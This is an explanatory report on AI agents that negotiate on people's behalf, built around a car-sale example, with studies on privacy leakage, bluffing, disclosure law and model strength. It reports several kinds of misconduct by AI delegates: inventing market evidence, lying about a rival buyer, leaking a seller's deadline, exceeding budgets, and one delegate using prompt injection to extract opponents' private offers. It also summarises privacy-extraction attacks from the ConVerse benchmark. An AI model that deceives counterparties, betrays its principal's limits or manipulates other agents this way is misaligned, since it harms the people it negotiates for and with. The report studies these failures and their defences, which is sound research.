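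| Training against a prying opponent on Llama-3.1-8B (Huang and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 37% to 6%, while task progress rose from 58% to 63% | Training covered replies to one simulated opponent, not whole negotiations with people |

SocialRL produced the largest gain in price. The untrained buyer opened at 96% of its limit on average, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed either. The car buyer with $14,000 to spend would open at about $5,000 instead of $13,400. The simulated sellers kept negotiating after offers like this, but many private sellers would stop replying.

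The invented evidence appeared in a price game based on Craigslist listings. The trained buyer began citing prices for similar items, although the game supplied none. Hua and colleagues treat this bluffing as a limitation. The reward depended on the price, and nothing penalised false claims about the market. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts suggests that a reward like this carries such a risk.

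Training for one kind of negotiation could also harm performance in another. Training a model to schedule meetings lowered its score in the Craigslist game from 0.32 to 0.17. The model also booked meetings less often than one trained on purchases (74% against 92%), though it got its principal's favourite slot more often (38% against 16%). Training on all six of the study's games in a chosen order avoided much of the harm and gave an average score of 0.63. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 without this training.

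Anthropic ran into a similar problem on a larger scale, according to the system card that Li and Shi cite. It had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonesty. Leaving it out of Opus 4.8 restored honesty but made the model easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Huang and colleagues checked for this side effect in a sample of replies. At most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. Rewarding secrecy may therefore lead to less lying than rewarding price does, but no study has compared the two rewards on the same model and task.

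### Running a test

A firm or an auditor can combine these methods to test the product, including the provider's standing rules, rather than just the model behind it. A private seller can run a small version of this test with a friend posing as the buyer.

1. Write scenarios from the kind of mandate the delegate will receive. Include some where no acceptable deal exists and some harmless requests that it should simply carry out.
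2. Invent a limit, a deadline and a few distinctive secrets for each scenario. Never use a real person's details.
3. Give the test buyer a fixed limit and fixed rules for making concessions. Run each scenario with a friendly buyer first, then change one tactic at a time, such as a false final offer or a request for the seller's limit.
4. Change the mandate partway through some of the runs.
5. Save every message and action, including the delegate's messages to its principal.
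6. Run the fixed checks first, then use a language model or a person to look for paraphrased secrets and false claims. Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Evaluation Methodology* follows the same order. A person should also review a sample of the judge's decisions.
7. Report each duty separately, along with the share of surplus and the number of wrongful refusals. Count a check only in runs where the delegate had a chance to fail it.
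8. Repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or its rules.

Small tests can reveal common faults but can't rule out rare ones. A delegate that breaches a duty in one negotiation out of ten has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a breach (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Ruling out a 1% breach rate with similar confidence takes about 300 runs without a breach.

Suppose an auditor tests the car seller's delegate using the mandate from earlier, without the winter tyres. The delegate must ask before accepting anything from $12,000 up to $13,200. The test buyer will pay up to $14,000, and will go above a "final" offer if the delegate refuses it twice. The log might look like this:

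| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delegate asks $14,500 and discloses the worn brakes | Candour: pass |
| 2 | The buyer offers $11,800 and asks why the owner is selling. The delegate replies that the car must go by the end of the month | Confidentiality: fail |
| 3 | The seller raises the floor to $12,500 | Nothing to check yet |
| 4 | The buyer offers $12,600. The delegate claims that someone else is coming to see the car tomorrow, which is false | Candour: fail |
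| 5 | The buyer offers $12,900 and calls it final. The delegate asks the seller to approve it without making a counter-offer | Obedience: pass. Diligence: fail |
| 6 | The seller approves, and the delegate accepts $12,900 | Loyalty: pass |

The run is a success if measured by deals closed, and the seller may be pleased with $400 more than the new floor. But the delegate won only 27% of the $1,500 available between $12,500 and $14,000. It also revealed the deadline, so the run isn't a faithful success under Liu's definition. The delegate also lied to the buyer, which the mandate had forbidden.

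The auditor can then estimate what revealing the deadline cost by replaying the negotiation from step 2 without that sentence. The delegate's replies will vary, so one replay isn't enough. If 20 replays with the sentence average $12,900 and 20 without it average $13,300, revealing the deadline cost the seller about $400.

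## Controlling what the delegate tells the other side

The car seller's delegate in that test gave the buyer a reason to wait by mentioning the end-of-month deadline. But the delegate still has to describe the car, argue for its price and, in some places, disclose that it is an AI. The mandate therefore needs to cover what the delegate must keep secret, what it may say to persuade the buyer, and what it must disclose.

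### How secrets get out

A direct statement, such as "the owner will take $12,000", is easier to spot than a hint. Huang and colleagues found that the leaks remaining in their trained models came mainly from over-elaboration, in which the delegate made a legitimate request but added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A delegate asked whether a car is still available might say yes and add that the owner hopes to sell before moving abroad.

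Refusing to answer a question can also reveal the owner's limits. Suppose the buyer asks whether the owner would take $11,000, and the delegate says no. The buyer then asks about $12,500, and the delegate replies that it can't discuss the owner's limits. The buyer can guess that the honest answer was yes. The delegate should give the same reply to every question about the owner's limits, starting with the first.

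A delegate can also reveal private information through attachments, even if it never mentions that information in a message. The service records that justify a higher price may show the owner's name and home address, and a photo of the car may contain the coordinates of the driveway.

### What the pattern of offers reveals

A delegate can also reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers. Suppose a seller's floor is $12,000, and the seller's delegate asks for $15,000, then $13,500, then $12,750. The price cuts are $1,500 and $750, so the second is half the first. If the pattern continues, the remaining cuts will be $375, $187.50 and so on, which add up to $750, and the offers will approach $12,000.

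For any three offers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ that close a constant share of the remaining gap, the buyer can calculate the end point directly:

floor = (x₁x₃ − x₂²) / (x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂)

Here that is 9,000,000 / 750 = 12,000. The buyer has to guess that the delegate follows such a rule and that the rule ends at the floor. Both guesses are reasonable if thousands of people use the same delegate and the buyer has records of earlier negotiations.

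The simplest defence is for the delegate to make its asking prices converge on a figure above its real floor. A delegate that asks $15,000, $14,000 and then $13,500 for a car appears to be heading for $13,000, even if it would accept less. This works until the car fails to sell at $13,000. If the delegate then cuts its price again, the buyer learns that $13,000 was not the floor.

Timing can also reveal information. If the delegate accepts an offer of $13,300 within seconds but takes an hour to answer one of $12,900, the buyer can infer that the lower offer needed the owner's approval. Waiting a similar time before every reply hides which offers need approval, but slows the negotiation.

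### Adding noise to the offers

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, proposes making the concessions partly random. The method begins with an ordinary plan for a buyer's delegate with a secret limit θ, an opening offer *o*₁ and *T* rounds. In round *t*, the delegate offers

o₁ + (θ − o₁) · (t/T)^α + noise

The exponent α sets how quickly the delegate concedes. The noise comes from a bell curve whose spread shrinks as the deadline approaches, in proportion to (1 − t/T)^β. A car buyer with a $14,000 limit might plan to offer $12,000, $13,000 and $14,000, but actually offer $12,300, $12,900 and $14,000. The noise is largest early on, when the pattern of offers reveals the most, and small at the end so that it doesn't spoil a deal. Software reduces any offer above the limit to the limit.

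Small changes in the seller's asking prices can make the buyer's estimate badly wrong. If the seller's delegate had asked for $13,600 and $12,700 instead of $13,500 and $12,750, the formula would have given a floor of $11,080. That error protects the seller, but a buyer who believes the estimate may hold out for $11,500 and lose the car.

The formal aim is differential privacy, a standard originally designed for databases. For any two similar limits θ and θ′, and any set of offer sequences S,

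Pr[offers in S, given θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[offers in S, given θ′] + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, someone watching the offers can hardly tell which of two possible limits the buyer set. Rani acknowledges that ε may be large in practice, which weakens the guarantee. The proof assumes that the software caps offers at a public ceiling, whereas the experiments capped them at the secret limit. Offers that bunch at exactly $14,000 reveal the limit, but with a higher public cap, the noise could push an offer above what the buyer would pay.

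The measured results are therefore more informative than the proof. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three kinds of program to predict the budget from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it fell within about $300 of the true budget. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct 10% of the time.

| | Ordinary concessions | Randomised concessions |
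|---|---|---|
| Budget guessed correctly | 82–83% | 33–40% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Agreed price as a share of the limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

Negotiations also took about 1.4 times as long. Rani counts the higher price as a small benefit, but a buyer with a $14,000 limit would pay about $250 more.

By a rough calculation, noise is worthwhile for the seller if at least one buyer in four would analyse the offers. Suppose that revealing the limit would cost the seller $600, as in Liu's tests, and that a completed deal is worth $1,000. Against a buyer who analyses the offers, noise cuts the chance of a correct guess by 46 percentage points, which saves about $270. The extra failed deals cost $66. This calculation ignores the delay and any effect on the price.

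Few private buyers today would try to exploit what the other side's delegate reveals, but a dealer with software and records of past negotiations is more likely to. Eidenmüller (2024) predicts in *Game Over* that sophisticated negotiators will use AI to exploit whatever information gaps remain.

Such opponents may also probe for private information. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), one agent tried to trick its opponent into revealing private information with prompt injection, which means slipping instructions for the model into an ordinary message. Rani's attackers couldn't probe like this, and they saw each negotiation only once. If a firm buys the same part every month at the same limit, its supplier can average many noisy patterns, and the noise then hides much less.

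### Who may know what

The $12,000 price floor is secret because the buyer could profit from knowing it. The seller's home address is private for a different reason, and a list of forbidden facts is not enough for the delegate to decide when to share it.

Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, treats privacy as the flow of information in ways that suit its setting. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about an illness. The doctor would breach the patient's privacy by passing the same fact to an employer. Whether sharing is proper depends on who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it and on what terms. A delegate selling a car can properly give the seller's address to a buyer whose visit the seller has approved, but not to a stranger who has only asked about the mileage.

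The level of detail a delegate shares matters too. Gomaa and colleagues describe a couple looking for a house. An estate agent needs to know that they want room for guests, but not that one partner's parents visit monthly from Vancouver. Similarly, a car buyer may want to know that most of the mileage was on motorways, but doesn't need to know that the seller was driving to a hospital for treatment.

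### How much delegates leak in tests

In the ConVerse benchmark, an assistant with access to its user's emails, calendar and financial records plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package. It deals with a service provider's agent that also tries to extract private information. In each of the 611 privacy attacks, that agent gives a plausible excuse for wanting the information. For example, the estate agent asks about retirement plans, supposedly to find homes that suit an active life. Against seven leading models of 2025, the attacks succeeded between 37% and 88% of the time.

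In ConVerse, the models that did their tasks better also leaked more. But when Huang and colleagues tested single replies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 leaked far less than small open models. The results may differ because ConVerse gives the assistant a mailbox to search, and a more capable assistant will find more there, including things it shouldn't pass on.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested delegates that had no hostile opponent. In each of 200 tasks, three to seven delegates had up to ten rounds to agree on a single proposal, and each held private information that affected what it could accept. In one task, a public official secretly needed a quick energy deal because a large project was coming. The official's delegate gave away part of the secret by telling a power company that "urgent pressures" were on the way.

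After each negotiation, GPT-5 judged which private items a reader could infer from the conversation. The table shows the share of private items that each model leaked.

| Model | Not told what was private | Told what to keep private | Told, but revealed in full anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
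| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Telling the delegates what to protect reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining leaks were partial, so a search for the exact secret would have missed them.

These rates are hard to interpret as failures of loyalty. *PiSAs* (2026), a later privacy benchmark, argues that MAGPIE's tasks become solvable once the delegates reveal their secrets, so withholding them can block an agreement. MAGPIE also attaches a penalty to each private item without specifying who may properly receive it. Some of the leaks might have been reasonable by the standard of contextual integrity.

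How much delegates leak depends heavily on the setting. Wang and Jiang (2026) tested eight models in more than 300 social scenarios without privacy instructions. When several agents worked for the same user, such as one for health and one for social plans, they leaked 40% to 67% of the private facts between those areas. Delegates of different users leaked 14% to 29%, and delegates competing with each other, for example over a job, leaked 8% to 10% of their own user's secrets. Wang and Jiang think open competition makes models more guarded. If so, the car seller's delegate may be more careful with the buyer than with a friendly mechanic's booking agent, which could later pass on what it heard.

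### Defences and what they cost

More detailed instructions are the easiest defence, but they can backfire. Wang and Jiang gave agents approved substitutes for sensitive facts, such as "some health considerations that limit activity" in place of a cancer diagnosis. In settings where the agents would otherwise have said nothing, they sometimes raised the subject to use the substitute, and leakage rose.

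A stronger defence is to give the delegate less information. Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024) designed AirGapAgent, in which one model sees the task and all of the user's data, and passes only what the task needs to a second model that talks to the outside party. The second model can't reveal data it never received, however clever the question. In their test, a single manipulative message cut an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent's success rate at protecting data from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent's rate was 97%.

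The car seller can use the same idea for the price. The seller could keep the $12,000 floor in ordinary software and tell the language model only that it must check before agreeing to anything under $13,200. A persuasive buyer might then extract the $13,200 figure, but not the floor.

Withholding information from a delegate has drawbacks, as Anthropic's Project Swap showed. A delegate that doesn't know about the dealer's offer can't tell that $11,900 is hopeless and $12,100 is worth discussing, so it has to ask its user more often. Gomaa and colleagues note that the same document often contains both useful and private facts. In one of their invented emails, a couple's list of what they need in a house also mentions their salaries and a fertility appointment. Blocking the whole email would keep the delegate from learning how many bedrooms the couple needs.

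Filters can instead act on each message. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One sits between the assistant and its user's data and passes on only the detail the task requires. The other sits between the delegates and turns the other side's free text into a fixed format, which removes most opportunities for manipulation. For the car, an incoming message might become "offer: $12,600; payment: cash; question: brakes".

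A fixed format also removes much of what makes a language-model delegate useful. It may have no place for an offer of $9,000 and a motorcycle, or for an honest explanation of why the buyer needs the car by Friday. The test of the filters is also easier than some real negotiations would be, because ConVerse's attackers drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists, whereas a determined buyer could keep trying.

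Huang and colleagues' training reduced leakage without these drawbacks, and the prying opponent was an important part of it. When the researchers dropped the opponent and instead scored replies directly against the list of secrets, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. The trained models kept more than 80% of the improvement when tested with an opponent not used in training.

But a principal can't train a commercial model, so this defence depends on the provider. The measured leakage may also understate the real leakage. Huang and colleagues had the same opponent guess the secrets from each reply at four randomness settings. Pooling the four sets of guesses uncovered 26% to 39% more secrets than any one set, and a patient buyer could also guess repeatedly and pool the results.

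### When telling the other side helps

An obvious objection to this secrecy is that people need to share information to find good deals. Suppose the car's seller and buyer have settled on $13,000, and the seller has agreed to add either the winter tyres or a promise to pay for any repairs in the first month. As before, the tyres are worth $100 to the seller and $400 to the buyer. The repair promise would cost the seller $500 on average, but it is worth only $200 to this buyer, who can fix most things.

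| Extra included | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair promise | $500 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| Winter tyres | $900 | $1,400 | $2,300 |

If both delegates keep quiet about what their principals want, they may well choose the repair promise. They will choose the tyres if each reveals which extra its principal prefers. The seller then gains $400 and the buyer $200, at the same price and without either learning the other's limit.

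Delegates should share the order of their priorities, but not how much each one is worth in dollars. A buyer who learns that promising repairs would cost the seller $500 could insist on the promise, then offer to drop it for $450 off the price. Trading information step by step also helps, with the seller's delegate revealing a preference only as the buyer's delegate reveals one.

Silence caused a similar problem in *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), where delegates with private calendars had to schedule a series of meetings. The best schedule depends on how much each change would inconvenience each person. Across seven model families, delegates that protected privacy by saying little sometimes left the others without the information they needed to share the inconvenience fairly. Sending more messages didn't reliably improve the schedules either, so what delegates revealed mattered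 more than how much they said.

A mandate can list which information the delegate may trade and which it must hide. The car seller might let the delegate reveal that the seller would rather not promise repairs, but not the seller's minimum price, the deadline or the dealer's offer.

### Bluffing and inventing facts

Keeping a limit secret isn't lying, but bluffing about it is harder to judge. The examples below assume that the seller would take $12,000 and has no other buyers.

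| What the delegate tells the buyer | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "I can't discuss the owner's lowest price." | True, and reveals nothing |
| "Three similar cars nearby cost more than $13,500." | Fair persuasion, if the delegate has checked |
| "The owner won't take less than $13,000." | A bluff about the limit |
| "Someone else has offered $13,400." | An invented fact |
| "The brakes are in good condition." | A false statement about the car |

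The case for allowing bluffs rests on convention. In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players expect bluffs and don't think worse of each other for them. American lawyers follow a limited version of this convention. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid false statements of material fact, but the official comment explains that statements about a party's intentions on an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count, so a lawyer can usually overstate the minimum a client would accept.

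This convention depends on both sides knowing about it. A private buyer may assume that software is only passing on its owner's instructions, and so believe a bluff that they would discount from a salesperson. Some providers also set a stricter standard. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may decline to share information. A principal can't assume that a delegate held to such a standard will bluff when told to.

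Inventing a rival buyer is much harder to defend, because the real buyer has no reason to treat it as a normal part of bargaining. It can also have legal consequences. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a competing offer to get a higher rent.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that principals lose much by forbidding lies. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, delegates that misbehaved earned no more than the others. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the delegates to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless ones did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a delegate can be ruthless without lying, and a well-timed bluff about price might gain more than hard bargaining over books.

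Anthropic appears to regard these questions as unsettled. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was consulting law firms ("Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals"). According to Colliander's summary of the report, Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. One idea was a document, signed by the user, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Parekh (2026) adds in *‘The Art of the AI Deal’* that the company is exploring "negotiation norms" for agents whose goals conflict. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

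Anthropic was also considering how suspicious a delegate should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. A delegate that keeps its principal's secrets can still serve them badly if it believes every bluff. Huang and colleagues tested how well models resist misleading material by mixing fabricated endorsements, false urgency and similar content into the evidence for financial, shopping and other decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 still chose the option supported by the genuine evidence 88% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 84% of the time. Three small open models did so 52% to 59% of the time, and training raised their scores to between 66% and 80%.

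These were choices between fixed options, but the remedy also applies to negotiations. If the buyer reports that a mechanic has found rust, the seller's delegate should ask for the mechanic's report before changing the price, rather than simply accepting or dismissing the claim.

### What the delegate has to disclose

The law sometimes overrides a principal's wish for secrecy. In many places, a private seller may stay silent about a car's faults but may not lie about them or mislead the buyer with half-truths. Dealers usually have to disclose more. Training a delegate to protect secrets could make it worse at meeting these duties. Huang and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether it does, because they left out cases where disclosure is compulsory, such as an immigration application that asks about earlier visa refusals. They suggest that software around the model could enforce such duties.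 For the car, a program could attach the required facts to every listing, so that disclosing them doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The delegate may also have to reveal that it is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The rule protects people, so its wording doesn't cover a message that only another delegate will read. A delegate often can't tell whether it is writing to a person or another delegate, so the safe course is to disclose in every first message.

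California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It bans misleading people online about whether they are dealing with a bot, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply.

Disclosing the use of an AI delegate can get the principal a worse offer. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, people offered slightly less to someone else's agent than to a person. This gives sellers a reason to hide their use of AI, but the EU's rule makes that harder by placing the duty to disclose on the provider.

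A notice at the start that an AI is writing doesn't excuse false statements later. Nobody was home when Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" to the man who had come for Robb's keyboard, so the message would have misled him even if he had known an AI wrote it.

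## Facing a stronger delegate

A seller's delegate can keep every secret and tell the truth but still get a poor price because the buyer's delegate bargains better, and the seller may never find out.

### Project Deal

The most realistic evidence on the cost of a weaker delegate comes from Project Deal, the forerunner of Project Swap. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the delegates, which then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

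Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with delegates haggling over the same belongings in each. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods for only one market, an all-Opus one in which the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Until the end, participants didn't know which market's deals would be carried out or that the delegates ran on different models.

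| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap this large if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 points higher | 6% |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model earned a seller about 13% of that price more and saved a buyer about 12%. Some individual gaps were much wider. In one market a Haiku delegate sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another an Opus delegate sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

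People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. When they ranked their results from all four markets, 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their Opus results, and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

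This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people in the sample, the share of such people who prefer Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. People can also easily overlook a couple of dollars on a second-hand item. A seller might notice losing $500 on a car, but only if they had another offer to compare it with.

The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, in a market that Anthropic hadn't tried to make competitive. Both models came from one company and differed widely in ability. Anthropic warns that the price gap may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities.

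### Why the percentages don't apply to a car

Thirteen percent of a $13,000 car is almost $1,700. Losing that much would leave the seller with about $11,300, which is less than the dealer's $12,000 offer. The seller would go to the dealer instead, so a weak delegate that respects its limit can't lose that much.

Old bikes and lab-grown rubies rarely have a trade-in value or a standard price, so their bargaining range can be wide relative to the price. The car's range, $12,000 to $14,000, is narrower in those terms. The cost of a weak delegate therefore depends more on the share of the surplus it loses than on the car's price. That share might be similar for a car and a bike, but Anthropic's price figures don't measure it.

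### Overspending and selling at a loss

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both delegates knew an item's real retail price, but only the seller's delegate knew the item's estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's delegate had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for up to 30 rounds.

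When two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, bargained with each other, they settled about 6% below the retail price. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%. The retail price probably limited how much weak buyers could overpay. Paying it in full would have meant paying only about 6.5% more than the strong buyer did, while a weak seller could lower the price much further before reaching the wholesale cost.

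Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the sellers' loss as up to 14% of profit, but the underlying figures are average sale prices, so the loss of profit would be larger. For example, a dealer who buys a car for $12,000 and sells it for $13,000 makes $1,000. If the sale price were 7% lower, the dealer would make only $90.

Some delegates also broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its buyer's budget 12% of the time and sold below cost 8% of the time. The six strongest models went over budget less than 3% of the time. Stanford HAI describes a delegate that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer wanted to spend $500. Other delegates revealed a generous budget early, and the seller's delegate raised its price above retail to match. Even without such mistakes, delegates with more money to spend usually won smaller discounts, although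 their instructions told them to get the lowest price.

OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 was the worst. Newer models have since replaced all nine models in this ranking, but whether a delegate will break its limits still matters for anyone using a small or old model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between delegates that had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. The weakest of their three tiers of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the top tier never did. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these deals.

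Even when both delegates avoid such mistakes, one can get much more of the surplus. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% |

Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a seller who switched to the smaller model would lose about 14 percentage points of the surplus, or $290 of the $2,000 in the car sale. A buyer who switched would lose only about 3 points, or $54. The dollar figures are rough because the negotiations were not about cars, but the choice of model again mattered more for the seller.

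A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will negotiate against another provider's model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 67% of the surplus as a buyer against the other two providers' top models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also a top model, kept only 27% as a seller. Knowing more than the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal either, since the better-informed side won less of the surplus with all five models tested in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026).

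### The model or the person instructing it

Project Deal suggests that instructions matter little. Some participants asked for tough bargaining, such as very low first offers, while others wanted their delegates to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers received or how much buyers paid. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

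In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the opposite. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate bargaining over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their share of the surplus.

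Although everyone had the same goal, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Differences in the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, even though the delegates weren't given this information. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing a delegate "machine fluency". In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) writes that poor instructions mainly set strict boundaries, such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and overall goals.

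Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, also found that results varied widely with the instructions delegates were given. They ran the competition mentioned earlier, in which one delegate used prompt injection. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for delegates that negotiated over furniture, rental contracts and job offers. Delegates with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals and earned more overall, although they earned fewer points from the rental and job deals they closed. Dominant delegates got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. Since entrants chose their own style, those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

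MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. The overall winner told its delegate to work out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. A delegate told to be ruthless did badly because others walked away. The delegate that used prompt injection asked its opponents to list three offers, from their first to their best, and assured them it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at getting a good price, but opponents rated it poorly.

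The three studies can all be right because they varied different things.

| Study | Models | Instructions | What made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Strong or weak | Drawn from a short interview with Claude | The model |
| *Agentic Interactions* | Little difference between those tried | Playbooks that people wrote and rehearsed | The instructions and their author |
| *Advancing AI Negotiations* | Not the focus | Instructions that entrants refined to win prizes | Preparation, warmth and technical tricks |

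Suppose a strong model and a good playbook each add $200 to the price of a car. If every seller uses the same model, all the differences in price will come from the playbooks, and if they all use the same playbook, the differences will come from the models. The interviews in Project Deal probably made people's instructions more alike than if they had written their own playbooks.

In Project Deal, sellers whose delegates had aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the gain was only about $1, which could easily be chance. That adjustment was right if those sellers simply owned better things. But a high asking price is also a bargaining tactic, so the adjustment may have removed part of the benefit of bargaining hard.

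Better models helped in Project Deal but made little difference in the Camry sales, which is harder to explain. The reason may be that Project Deal left more to the model's judgement. Its delegates had to find trading partners in a market of hundreds of items, while the Camry delegates had a detailed playbook and only one price to settle. Anthropic describes its results as "somewhat in tension" with those of Imas and colleagues.

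Liang and Xu also found that a delegate's instructions can affect the outcome more than the choice of model. They told each delegate how costly delay was for both sides. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer won about 67% of the surplus when it was the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was. The effect might be smaller in a private sale, where neither side knows how patient the other is.

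A car seller should therefore improve the instructions first, since that takes only time. Paying for a stronger model may also be worthwhile. If the model gets $290 more for a car, that easily covers a $20 subscription, but someone selling old bikes would have to sell several to recover the $20.

### What the weaker side can do

Limits enforced by ordinary software are the protection with the best evidence. In Liu's tests, such a check eliminated deals beyond the principal's limit, and Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weaker models. But a minimum price only prevents sales below it, and a strong buyer can still win almost all of the surplus above it.

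Buyers can also give their delegate a smaller budget. Zhu, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a delegate with $13,200 to spend may bargain harder than one with $14,000. With the smaller budget, the delegate may walk away from a car available for $13,500, so the buyer should require it to ask first.

Getting several offers reduces the need to bargain well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $12,000 to $15,000. Suppose also that a weak delegate wins only 30% of the surplus when it haggles with one buyer.

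| How the seller sells the car | Average gain over the dealer's offer |
|---|---|
| Weak delegate haggles with one buyer | $450 |
| Evenly matched delegate haggles with one buyer | $750 |
| Weak delegate holds one buyer to $13,500 | $750 |
| Two buyers bid against each other | $1,000 |
| Three buyers bid against each other | $1,500 |

The last two rows assume that each buyer keeps bidding up to its limit, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest limit. A weak delegate with two real bidders then does better than an evenly matched one with a single buyer. Finding another buyer takes time, but even a weak delegate can contact people with little effort. In one small example from Project Deal, an Opus delegate asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku delegate asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

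A posted price removes haggling. A seller's delegate only has to refuse lower offers, a rule that software can enforce, though half of the buyers in the example would not buy at $13,500. A buyer at a fixed-price dealer pays the same whichever delegate it uses. The small losses among weak buyers in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulations indirectly support this remedy, but a posted price protects the buyer only if it is reasonable. Buyers who could have haggled for less also lose that advantage.

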